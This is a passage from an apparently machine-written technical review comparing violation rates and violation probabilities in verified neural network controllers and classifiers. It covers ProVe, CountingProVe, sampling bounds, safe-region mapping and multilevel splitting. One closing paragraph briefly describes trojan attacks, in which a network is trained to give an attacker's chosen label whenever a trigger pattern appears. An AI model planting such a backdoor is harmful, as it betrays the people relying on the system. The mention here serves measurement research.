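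The ranges are often wider than necessary because the arithmetic treats each quantity as independent. For x between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Cutting the box reduces the error. On the half where x is below 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5, and each further cut halves the range.

A safety property for a robot usually compares several outputs, since the robot takes the action with the highest value. A box is safe if the forbidden action's highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other action. A box violates the property if the forbidden action's lowest possible value is above the highest possible value of every other action. If neither condition holds, ProVe cuts the box into smaller boxes and checks those. The boxes do not depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many at once.

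Cutting stops at a minimum step, which for the navigation robot is the precision of its laser scanner. Some boxes may still be undecided at that point. In the 2024 paper, Corsi and colleagues describe ProVe as a tool that over-approximates the unsafe region, so its violation rate is an upper bound on the share of violating inputs. The upper bound in the 2021 paper is instead on the probability of failure.

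In 2021 Corsi and colleagues compared ProVe with Neurify, another verifier based on ranges, on the 15 standard ACAS Xu properties. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527, 22 times as long. Almost four fifths of the saving came from property 2, and ProVe was slower on four properties. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of rounds of cutting, so larger problems need an approximation.

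### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the 2023 counting paper, makes an exact count in one small box and scales it up. A single run has five steps:

1. Sample violating inputs in the current box and find their median along one of the inputs.
2. Cut the box at the median, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
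4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly.
5. Multiply the count by 2^s, divide by the size of the whole region, and multiply by a safety factor 2^(−β).

Without the safety factor, the result would on average equal the true violation rate, wherever the cuts fall. Each violating input survives each of the s coin tosses with probability 1/2, so it survives all of them with probability 1/2^s, and multiplying by 2^s cancels this out. Badly placed cuts only make the result vary more from run to run. With the safety factor, the average is 2^(−β) times the true violation rate.

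The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with a probability of at most 1/k. The true rate is 2^β times the average result, so a run overestimates it with a probability of at most 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues set β = 0.02, which makes this probability 98.6%. A single run therefore guarantees almost nothing. But the program performs t = 350 runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. The probability of that is at most

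2^(−βt) = 2^(−7) = 0.78%,

and so the lowest result is a valid lower bound with at least 99.2% confidence.

To obtain an upper bound, the program counts safe inputs in the same way and subtracts the resulting lower bound on the safe rate from 100%. The guaranteed confidence that both bounds are correct is lower than the confidence in each bound alone, although Marzari and colleagues state that it is the same. Each bound can fail with a probability of up to 0.78%, so the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 1.56%, the sum of the two (a union bound). The guaranteed confidence for the interval is therefore 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% in their tables. Using independent coin tosses for the two bounds leaves it at 98.4%. To guarantee 99%, the program would need 383 runs per bound instead of 350.

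The correction probably matters little in practice, because Markov's inequality usually gives a very loose bound. The interval contains the exact rate for all three networks with an exact count.

The choice of β has a larger effect. If every cut balanced the inputs perfectly, the lower bounds on the violation rate and the safe rate would each be 2^(−β) times the true rate. The table compares the resulting intervals with those Marzari and colleagues report for a two-input network with an exact violation rate of 55.22%.

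| β | Runs | Interval with perfectly balanced cuts | Reported interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.5% to 55.8% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.5% to 58.2% | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 minutes |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.5% to 84.2% | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 seconds |

The same calculation explains why the method does badly on safe networks. A network with no violations has a safe rate of 100%, but with β = 0.02 the results for the safe rate average 98.6%. The program keeps the lowest result, so the upper bound on the violation rate will rarely be below 1.4%. Marzari and colleagues list five ACAS Xu networks that never violate property 3, and their upper bounds range from 2.26% to 2.88%. The lower bound also has a weakness at low rates, because a single run that ends in a box without violations reduces it to zero. In their 2024 paper, Corsi and colleagues report that CountingProVe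 performs poorly when the violation rate is about 1% or less. In those cases they repeat the analysis with ProVe or with Marabou, an exact verifier.

### The ACAS Xu intervals

Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Marzari and colleagues computed intervals for the share of violating inputs in the 34 networks that they list as violating this property. Each interval took about four hours to compute, and the intervals are 2.83 percentage points wide on average. For network 2_7, the interval runs from 2.35% to 5.22%.

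To illustrate the lower bound for network 2_7, they write that a grid with three decimal places contains at least 23,547 violating points, whereas an ordinary verifier returns a single counterexample. But 23,547 is 2.35% of 1,001², the number of points on a grid with two inputs, and the network has five. The correct grid has 1,001⁵ points, or about 10¹⁵, and 2.35% of them is about 23.6 trillion. The mistake does not affect the violation rate. The comparison with a single counterexample means little in any case, because a finer grid can make the count arbitrarily large.

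Network 3_3 is also on the list, but its interval runs from 0% to 2.54%, so it may have no violations at all. In an appendix to the same paper, Marzari and colleagues ran an ordinary yes-or-no verifier on a few of the networks, and in 74 seconds it proved that network 3_3 never violates property 2. At most 33 of the 34 networks therefore violate the property, and for network 3_3 the verifier was faster and more informative than the count.

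### Random sampling

A uniform sample estimates the violation rate directly, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits its error. With n samples, the probability that the sampled share differs from the violation rate by more than e is at most

2 × exp(−2ne²).

Estimating the share of violating inputs to within one percentage point with 99% confidence requires n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.01²), or 26,492 samples. This number does not depend on how many inputs the network has, so a robot with 200 sensors needs no more samples than one with two, although each run of the network takes longer.

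In their paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues used estimates from one million random samples to check their results. The table compares some of these estimates with the earlier counts. The times come from different computers.

| Network | Inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe | One million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 20.78% in 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes | not reported |
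| Model_5_09 | 5 | none in 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% in 122 minutes | not reported |
| Model_10_76 | 10 | none in 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% in 300 minutes | not reported |
| ACAS Xu 2_7 | 5 | none in 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% in 240 minutes | 2.65% in 0.5 seconds |
| ACAS Xu 2_9 | 5 | none in 24 hours | 0.18% to 2.77% in 239 minutes | 0.30% in 0.5 seconds |
| ACAS Xu 3_3 | 5 | none in 24 hours | 0% to 2.54% in 245 minutes | 0% in 0.5 seconds |

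By Hoeffding's inequality, one million samples give an error of at most 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence. This puts the violation rate of network 2_7 between 2.49% and 2.81%. The CountingProVe interval is almost nine times as wide and took four hours to compute, while sampling took half a second. Both papers test property 2 on 33 of the same ACAS Xu networks. For all 33, the sampled rate lies inside the CountingProVe interval, usually near the lower end. The intervals therefore seem to be correct, but they take longer to compute than sampled estimates and give less information about the violation rate.

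CountingProVe itself does much of this sampling. With its ACAS Xu settings, it samples three million points to find each median. Drawing one per cent as many points uniformly from the whole region would be enough to estimate the violation rate to within a percentage point.

Marzari and colleagues probably use this roundabout method because they adapted it from an algorithm for counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Perhaps only one assignment in 2⁵⁰ does so, and a uniform sample would almost certainly contain none. Uniform sampling does find violations in neural networks with violation rates of several percent.

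When violations are very rare, sampling may find none, but this does not prove that the violation rate is zero. If n samples contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation with a probability above 95%. For network 3_3, one million samples without a violation give an upper bound of 0.0003%, which is several thousand times lower than CountingProVe's 2.54%.

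Measuring a very small rate is harder than bounding it. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% of its value, with 99% confidence, takes about 660 million uniform samples, unless one uses sampling methods designed for rare events. Whether such a small rate matters depends on the deployment distribution.

### Mapping the safe region

Sampling is hard to beat for estimating the violation rate alone, but it returns only scattered points, and people who want to repair a network or block its unsafe actions need to know which regions to avoid. The paper on safe regions uses a method called ε-ProVe to divide the precondition region into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes. It works like ProVe but replaces interval arithmetic with sampling. In each box, it runs the network on 3,500 random inputs. It labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate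 it. If the results are mixed, it splits the box.

A box that passes this test may still contain violations. If 0.5% of a box violates the property, the probability that 3,500 samples all miss that part is 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the probability that any box passes despite a violating share of 0.5% or more is well below 0.1%. Marzari and colleagues allow for the number of boxes here, but not in their two-sided interval. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each "safe" box on the resulting map violates the property. They checked the map of one two-input network with ProVe, which found no violations in 250 of the map's 252 boxes and violation rates of 0.031% and 0.049% in the other two.

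The map is much quicker to compute than an exact count. For network 2_7, it took 24 seconds and labelled 95.69% of the region safe, in 2,165 boxes. The sampled safe rate is 97.35%, so the map misses part of the safe region along the edges. A navigation network with 22 inputs took about a minute, and the map covered 64.7% of the region against a sampled safe rate of 67.6%. The running time and the number of boxes depend heavily on where the program cuts. For network 2_1, a rule that looked for the cut best separating safe from violating samples gave 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds, while choosing the input to cut at random gave 22,853 boxes and took over four minutes.

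Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, map the safe region without needing a confidence level. The safe region is the preimage of the allowed outputs, meaning the set of inputs that lead to them. Within a box of inputs, their program replaces the network with linear functions that never exceed its true values, so wherever these functions satisfy the property, the network does too. The inputs where they satisfy it form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the program can calculate its volume exactly if the network has few input variables. If the polytope covers too little of the safe region, the program cuts the box and finds a polytope for each part. These polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes add up to a proven lower bound on the safe rate. The program uses random samples to help choose where to cut, but the proof does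 not rely on them.

One example network takes two inputs and identifies which of four parking spaces a point lies in. Two polytopes, found in under a second, prove that the network is right on at least 95.2% of the first space, so the violation rate is at most 4.8%. A second example uses a vertical collision avoidance system for aircraft, in situations where one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Six polytopes, found in 5.6 seconds, prove that the network gives the correct advice on at least 90.8% of the region, so the violation rate is at most 9.2%. An older method that computes the whole preimage exactly took an average of 6,363 seconds on this system's networks. For the same task, Zhang and colleagues needed 11 seconds to cover about 91% of the preimage.

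This method also works less well on larger networks. For a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, 1,002 polytopes covered only about 58% of the safe region after 21 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a classifier of handwritten digits. Their polytopes covered about 75% of the safe region when every pixel could change by up to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 17% when the limit was 0.09. Every polytope is still proven safe, but these percentages are estimates from random samples.

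### Using the map

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues proposed using ProVe's list of violating boxes while the robot is running. Before each action, a simple controller checks whether the current input lies in one of the boxes, and if it does, the robot can refuse the action. Their robotic arm needs about 0.01 seconds for each step of two degrees. Searching the whole list took less time than that for their trained arms, which had low violation rates, but at a rate of about 12% it would have taken about a second, too long for the arm to move without pauses. A low violation rate is useful here because it tends to keep the list short, even if it is a poor guide to the probability of unsafe behaviour.

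An engineer can also use a map to calculate the violation probability for any deployment distribution by adding up the probabilities that an input falls in each violating box. The two-input robot has only one such box, with a probability of 2% in the open space and 18% in the crowded one. When the robot moves to a new building, the engineer can repeat the sum with new data without rerunning the verifier. The 10% violation rate is not enough for this calculation because it does not show where the box is.

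Without data about use, the only guarantee that applies to the deployment distribution is a proof that there are no violations. The confidence levels of CountingProVe, ε-ProVe and uniform sampling all refer to inputs drawn uniformly. The proven volumes of Zhang and colleagues need no confidence level, but they are also shares of the region.

Hoeffding's inequality and the 3/n rule hold for independent samples from any distribution, not only a uniform one. If an engineer independently draws 26,492 inputs from the deployment distribution, the share of violations among them estimates the probability of a violation in deployment to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Such a sample is hard to obtain because successive readings from one run depend on each other. A log of 26,492 readings from a single afternoon therefore contains much less information than the same number of readings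 from separate runs.

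## Simulation studies that compare the share with observed failures

The simplest way to test whether the violation rate works as a probability of unsafe behaviour is to run the network in a simulator and count how often it breaks the safety property. Published comparisons rarely include that count. Most compare the rate with something related, such as a plot of visited states, a success rate or a number of collisions. They give some support for using the rate to rank networks, but very little for treating it as a probability.

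### Visited states and violating states

Corsi and colleagues base their upper-bound claim on their CartPole plots, in which the violations fell on inputs that rarely occurred in 10,000 episodes. The inference may well be right for the network they plotted, but it does not extend to other networks. The visited states depend on where the episodes start and on what the network does, so a network that lets the pole swing more widely would visit different states, as would the same network if someone bumped the cart. An upper bound has to hold in all these cases, and results from one policy in one environment can show only that it sometimes holds.

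The plots also don't show why the overlap is so small. In the group's 2020 paper, the CartPole properties apply only when the pole leans more than about 5.5 degrees to one side. A good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so most of the states it visits are outside the precondition, where it cannot break the property. If the 2021 plots used the same properties, visited and violating states would hardly overlap even if the network pushed the wrong way every time the pole leaned. To test the bound, one would need to know what share of the visited states within the precondition violate the property, which neither paper reports.

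The 2020 precondition covers cart positions from −2.88 to 2.88, but an episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre. One sixth of the positions that count towards the violation rate therefore cannot occur while an episode is running.

Pore and colleagues made similar plots for their surgical arm, using 1,000 episodes and two of the network's inputs, the arm's position along one axis and its distance from the target. The visited states lay roughly along a straight line. Most of the violations were away from this line, at low positions and fairly large distances, and the team concluded that the arm rarely encounters them. A line covers almost none of the plotted area, so a uniform distribution gives almost no weight to the states that the arm visits. The plots suggest that the violation rate is a poor estimate of this arm's violation probability, and probably too high.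 The paper does not report how many violations or collisions occurred in the 1,000 episodes, so the size of the error is unknown.

Rarely visited states can still cause failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) picked six CartPole controllers with nearly perfect scores and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. The controllers were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. One of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so 10,000 episodes would have had about a 0.1% chance of including such a failure. Corsi and colleagues are therefore right that simulation can miss violations. But a failure probability of about one in eight million is very low, and whether it is acceptable depends on how often the machine runs and how serious a failure would be.

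A network can also score well while failing much more often. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), the researchers trained networks for CartPole and a simulated quadrotor, then sampled operating scenarios to check, with 99% confidence, whether the probability of a violation was below 1%. Networks trained with standard deep reinforcement learning earned comparable rewards but failed the check.

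A simulation can also start the machine near inputs that violate the property. Corsi and colleagues (2024) measured collisions from random starting states and then from states close to the violating inputs that ProVe had found. They concluded that formal search finds dangerous inputs that even extensive random sampling misses. The collision rate from starts near violations describes what happens once the machine is in such a state and does not include the probability of reaching it.

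### Aircraft collision estimates

Only the 2021 ProVe paper compares a range of violation rates with a range of collision figures. Corsi and colleagues trained many networks for HorizontalCAS, the open-source version of the aircraft system, and selected six that earned the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. Their two properties forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right.

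| Violation rate | Estimated collisions | Rate divided by collisions |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% | 3.5 |
| about 40% | 9.34% | 4.3 |
| about 30% | 8.22% | 3.6 |
| about 20% | 5.04% | 4.0 |
| about 10% | 3.71% | 2.7 |
| about 5% | 0.72% | 6.9 |

The two orderings agree completely. If violation rates were unrelated to collisions, six networks would fall into the same order by chance only once in 720 times, so the association is probably real. But the test was fairly easy, because the team chose networks whose rates were far apart. An engineer is more likely to be choosing between networks with rates of, say, 5% and 7%, and six widely spaced examples provide little evidence about how well violation rates can guide that choice.

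The violation rate is much less useful for predicting the collision figure. A straight line fitted to the six networks puts collisions at about 0.27 times the rate, a factor that nobody could have known without the collision figures. The line predicts 2.6% for the network with a 10% rate, which has 3.71%, and 1.3% for the network with a 5% rate, which has 0.72%. The relative errors are largest for the safest networks, which are the ones somebody might want to use. Collisions are 12% lower at a 30% rate than at a 40% rate, but 81% lower at a 5% rate than at a 10% rate.

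Corsi and colleagues obtained these figures by comparing the networks' actions with the correct actions in an existing dataset of safety-critical situations. They call the figures the real collision probability, but they did not run any flights, real or simulated. The table therefore compares a share of a region with what is, in effect, a share of a dataset, and neither reflects how often each situation occurs in flight. A wrong action also need not lead to a collision, since the network can correct it at the next step.

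All six collision figures are lower than the corresponding violation rates, as expected if the rate were an upper bound. But Corsi and colleagues also tested a seventh network, which satisfies all 15 standard ACAS properties and so has a violation rate of zero on them. Its collision figure is 0.56%. They take this as evidence that the 15 properties do not cover everything that can go wrong, which seems correct. It also means that a violation rate cannot be an upper bound on collisions unless the properties cover every way of colliding.

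An earlier experiment, by Corsi and colleagues in 2020, came closer to the right comparison. They ran ACAS networks in simulation, counted how often the networks broke three of the standard properties, and plotted the results against safe rates from a formal verifier. They treated the formal rate as the true value and simulation as an imprecise estimate of it. But if a simulation visits some states more often than others, then with enough runs it converges on the probability of satisfying the property under the simulator's own distribution of states, not on the safe rate. The mismatch they described as imprecision may be mostly the difference between the share and the probability.

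### Safe rates during training

The group also tracked safe rates during training. The 2020 and 2021 papers both plot the safe rate against the success rate for a wheeled robot and a robotic arm, averaged over several training runs (five per task in 2020). In both robots, the safe rate starts high while the robot still fails at its task, and later rises together with the success rate. Late in training, the safe rate falls or becomes unstable, although the robot keeps succeeding. This late fall does not occur in CartPole, which only the 2020 paper includes.

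Corsi and colleagues attribute the high early values to an untrained machine's tendency to stay still or move around the same point. Even a safe rate of 100% does not rule out collisions. In the 2021 study, the navigation robot drove at a constant speed and had to satisfy three properties: go straight if the target is ahead and the way is clear, never turn left with an obstacle close on the left, and never turn right with one close on the right. A network that always goes straight satisfies all three for every input, so its violation rate is zero, but the robot would hit any wall in its path.

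The late fall in the safe rate is harder to interpret. Corsi and colleagues attributed it to the robot taking shorter paths closer to obstacles, and concluded that it was behaving unsafely despite its high success rate. But a run that ends in a collision is not a success, so a high success rate also means that collisions stayed rare. The new violations may have been on inputs that the robot did not encounter, or the robot may have encountered them and taken the wrong action without colliding. Counting violations during the runs would have shown which explanation was right, but neither paper reports such a count.

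A more general difficulty is that training changes the deployment distribution along with the network, because the network's actions affect its later inputs. Suppose that, late in training, the violation rate near obstacles rises from 5% to 10%, and the share of decisions taken near obstacles rises from 5% to 20%. If inputs are uniform within the precondition, the probability of a violation per decision increases eightfold, from 0.25% to 2%, although the violation rate only doubles.

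An engineer therefore cannot use the states visited by one network to estimate the violation probability of the next, and has to collect new data after every round of training. The violation rate needs no new runs, which is an advantage when comparing many candidates, but it ignores any difference in which states the candidates visit.

### Using the violation rate to train networks

If the violation rate distinguishes better networks from worse ones, lowering it during training should make a robot safer. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues tested this on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023). Exact verification was too slow to repeat throughout training, so they estimated the rate from random samples and subtracted the estimate from the robot's reward as a penalty. With 100 samples, the estimate took about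 0.05 seconds and averaged 76.0%, compared with 76.5% from ProVe, which took more than two and a half minutes.

They compared this penalty with no penalty, a penalty for each collision, and Lagrangian PPO, which tries to keep collisions below a set limit. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated most of the comparison with more sensors and added CROP, which creates new safety properties from collisions during training. In both papers, the researchers measured violation rates formally and tested the networks in an environment not used in training. The table gives the violation rates, summed over all properties, for networks trained with moving obstacles, and the mean cost, which reflects collisions, in the new environment.

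| Training method | Rates, Marchesini and colleagues | Test cost | Rates, Marzari and colleagues | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 52.0 | – | – |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.44 | 25.5 | 2.17 | 2.4 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.37 | 18.2 | 2.03 | 2.1 |
| Penalty from sampled violation rate | 0.31 | 17.9 | 1.83 | 84.9 |
| CROP | – | – | 1.66 | 1.8 |

(Marzari and colleagues label their rates as percentages, and Marchesini and colleagues give no unit. The two papers also use different numbers of properties, so the rates are comparable only within a column.)

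In the first experiment, the four methods ranked in the same order by violation rate as by test cost, but the sizes of the differences were less consistent. Among networks trained with fixed obstacles, the collision penalty gave a summed violation rate only 2% lower than no penalty (1.21 compared with 1.24), but half the test cost. Test cost also depends on how many goals the robot reaches. Lagrangian PPO had nearly the lowest test cost, but it reached only 2.5 goals on average, compared with 7.7 for the violation penalty, and its cost per goal was the highest of the four.

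In the second experiment, the ranking is badly wrong for one method. Networks trained with the sampled violation rate have the second-lowest formal rates but a test cost of 84.9, about 35 times that of the next-worst method. The simulator lets a robot continue after a collision, so perhaps some of these robots became stuck inside an obstacle and collided at every step, which one could not predict from a violation rate.

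Marchesini and colleagues compute the training penalty only when the robot's current state lies within a precondition, so a robot that spends more time close to obstacles accumulates more penalty. The penalty therefore combines the violation rate with how often the robot meets the precondition, which the rate alone leaves out. The reduction in collisions is good evidence for this combination, but weaker evidence for the rate alone.

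Marzari and colleagues also convert differences in violation rates into numbers of collisions, a mistake that comes from reading a share as a probability. They report that an improvement of 5.87% corresponds to 11,740 fewer collisions, but 11,740 is 5.87% of the 200,000 random points they used to compute the rate. Those points are hypothetical inputs, not situations the robot encountered. If they had used twice as many points, the same improvement would have corresponded to twice as many fewer collisions.

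In the surgical experiment, Pore and colleagues penalised the simulated arm for collisions and for leaving the safe workspace, then measured the effect on violation rates. The average rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The arm exposed the tumour about equally well in both cases, with average scores of 0.41 and 0.42. The drop suggests that the violation rate measures something relevant to unsafe behaviour. The results cannot show whether the penalised network would have harmed fewer patients, or even touched fewer simulated organs.

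In the same study, averaging violation rates across properties affects how the networks rank. One network, trained on only three of the properties, has an average rate of 14.52%, much higher than the 3.07% of the network ranked safest. But on the property that protects the side with the spinal column, the first network has no violations, while the network ranked safest has a rate of 24.4%. Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties by importance in future work.

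### From violations to collisions

Even a correct violation probability might not predict collisions. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this possible to check by computing a share of visited states instead of a share of a region. For each state along a robot's path, they calculated the range of actions the network could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then tested nine actions from that range and counted the state as safe if none would lead to a collision before the next decision. States that the robot visits often are counted more often, which removes the mismatch with the uniform distribution.

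They compared seven training methods in simulation, including their own, VIA.

| Method | Unsafe share of visited states | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| VIA | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TD3 | 1.6% | 15.0% |
| RCPO | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| WCSAC | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| TD7 | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | 5.9% | 24.0% |

VIA is best on both measures, and 16 of the 21 pairs of methods have the same order on both. However, TD3 has the second-lowest share of unsafe states but collides almost four times as often as RCPO. This may be partly because unsafe states come in clusters. In TD3's successful runs, 1.1% of states were unsafe, compared with 14.8% in the runs that ended in a collision. A network that is briefly at risk in many runs can have a higher share of unsafe states than one that is rarely at risk but collides when it is.

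He and colleagues also tested VIA on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. The share of safe states barely changed, from 99.1% in simulation to 99.2%, but collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs, so an engineer who relied on the share would have missed the increase. The researchers interpret the stable share as a sign that the network kept its safety margins, and they attribute the worse performance to sensor noise and delays between command and movement. Their check allows for small sensor errors, but it predicts the robot's movement from an idealised model, so a delay outside that model would not lower the safe share.

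This is the only physical test here with a collision count. The two papers on training penalties also describe tests on a real TurtleBot3, but with videos rather than numerical results.

How often a machine meets each type of hazard can also reverse how the types rank. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, records both how often a safety rule applies and how often the robot then breaks it. On a set of simulated household tasks, situations with a risk of collision arose 8.3 to 18.8 times per episode, while situations in which the robot had to release an object stably arose only 1.5 to 2.2 times. As a result, the types of hazard rank differently by violations per episode than by violations per opportunity. A violation rate is closer to the second measure, because it also leaves out how often the rule applies. Episodes with at least one collision violation contained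 3.1 to 4.5 such violations on average, so violations in these tasks are far from independent.

### Shares of starting positions

A share can give a sound estimate of failures if it is measured over starting positions and accounts for the whole run from each one. König and colleagues took this approach with MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 equal intervals and tried to prove, for each one, that the car would reach the top within 200 steps. Across their 12 decision-tree controllers, they proved this for an average of 55.7% of the intervals.

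The simulator draws starting positions uniformly from this range, so the remaining 44.3% is an upper bound on the average probability that a run fails. This is probably close to the true value, because 98.6% of the unproven intervals contain a starting position from which the car fails, and each interval is very narrow. The bound requires no assumption about the distribution of later states, because the controller and the physics determine them from the starting position.

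König and colleagues then retrained the controllers, starting half of the practice runs from the intervals where the proof had failed. This produced a controller that provably succeeds from every starting position in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 of 60 when all practice runs began from the usual range. The improvement came from knowing where the failures were, which cannot be learned from a single percentage.

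The method needs an exact model of how the machine moves, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. CartPole has only four variables, yet the program ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts, and it proved no controller safe for the full 200 steps. The estimate for MountainCar holds only for the simulator's own starting distribution. If the car usually started from the part of the valley where the proofs fail, the probability of failure could be far above 44.3%. Changing the starting distribution would not affect a controller that succeeds from every starting position.

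## Experiments that state the input distribution

The 44.3% bound for MountainCar applies to actual runs because the simulator draws starting positions from a known distribution. Some researchers similarly choose a distribution for a network's inputs and estimate the probability that an input drawn from it violates the property. This gives a true violation probability for that distribution, but how well it carries over to deployment depends on how closely the distribution resembles real use. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, and a typical question is how often random noise changes the label a network gives a picture.

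### Splitting a tiny probability into larger ones

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate violation probabilities too small for plain sampling. The user supplies a network, an input distribution (the "input model") and a score that is zero or higher exactly when the network violates the property. For a classifier, the score is the highest value the network gives to any label other than the original, minus its value for the original label, so a score just below zero means the label has almost changed.

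Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with a standard error of 10% would take about 10¹² plain samples. Multilevel splitting, a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 in work on particle transmission, avoids this by setting a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero. The violation probability is then a product:

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ 0, given the last level below zero).

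Ten factors of 0.1 give 10⁻¹⁰, and a probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, the program works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the input model and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
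5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level reaches zero. Multiply the shares of survivors.

The fourth step spreads the copies out so that they resemble fresh draws from the inputs above the level. If the copies were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a standard error of 3%, and the product of ten factors would have a standard error of about 9.5%. The program would need roughly 100 million runs of the network, ten thousand times fewer than plain sampling. In practice the copies remain somewhat dependent, and Webb and colleagues found that keeping more than a tenth of the inputs at each level biased the estimates for rarer events.

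The program would run forever on a network without violations, so it stops and reports zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. In one experiment the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero therefore doesn't prove that the network has no violations, but any positive estimate comes with inputs that violate the property.

The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. All 500 of its properties could be verified exactly, and 328 hold while 172 fail. Splitting and plain sampling both estimated a violation probability of zero for all 328 that hold. Plain sampling found no violation for eight of the 172 failing properties, even with ten billion samples, while splitting found violations for all of them. For the more common violations, where plain sampling is reliable, the two estimates agreed closely. The other tests measured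 how often noise changes the label a network gives a picture.

| Network | Inputs | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | 6 | 10 billion samples, about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 5 billion samples, about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 5 billion samples, about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
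| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100), about 2 million parameters | 3,072 | 5 million samples, about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The method accepts any input model, but these experiments all use a uniform one, either over a property's region or over a box around a single picture. Each estimate is therefore a violation rate over a very small precondition. If every pixel of a digit may change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the box covers at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of all images, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. A violation rate over all images would give no information about such a box. Measuring around real pictures brings the estimate much closer to actual use, although real disturbances such as blur and poor light change neighbouring pixels together, while uniform noise changes each one independently.

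Changing the size of the box can also reverse which of two models has the lower violation probability. Webb and colleagues measured a digit classifier's violation probability on 50 test images as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Violations became rarer with training when the changes tested were up to 0.2. When they were up to 0.3, violations became rarer at first but started to become more common again after about 20 passes through the data. An engineer choosing between an earlier and a later version would therefore need to know how much noise the camera adds to each pixel.

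### Counting with a guaranteed relative error

Splitting gives accurate estimates in these tests but does not guarantee accuracy. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, offer a guarantee for binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron has two possible outputs. Their tool, NPAQ, translates the network and the property into a logical formula, so that counting the formula's solutions counts inputs. An existing program then divides the solutions at random into small buckets, counts the solutions in one bucket and multiplies by the number of buckets.

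The user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a true count of 1,000, the result lies between 667 and 1,500 with the chosen confidence. The relative error stays the same even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ other inputs. According to Baluta and colleagues, the running time does not depend on the true count.

The guarantee limits the size of the networks. The team tested 84 networks with one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons and at most 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within a 24-hour limit. The largest network that Webb and colleagues tested has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest NPAQ network.

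Baluta and colleagues write that turning their count into a probability by dividing it by the number of possible inputs "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution", and they leave weighted counting to future work. The assumption matters even within a small neighbourhood. One of their applications is to count the misclassified images that differ from a given image in at most k bits. If the image has 100 black or white pixels and k = 5, about 79 million images are within five flips, and 95% of them have exactly five. If a faulty camera flips each pixel independently with a probability of 1%, exactly five flips occur in only 0.3% of pictures, and at most one flip occurs in 74%. A network that fails on every image with exactly five flips and on no others would therefore have a violation rate of 95% but a violation probability of 0.3%.

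In a trojan attack, an attacker trains a network to give a chosen label whenever the input contains a certain pattern. One of their experiments found that the attack's success rate on real test images carrying the pattern could differ significantly from the rate counted over all possible inputs carrying it.

### Adding up probabilities instead of volumes
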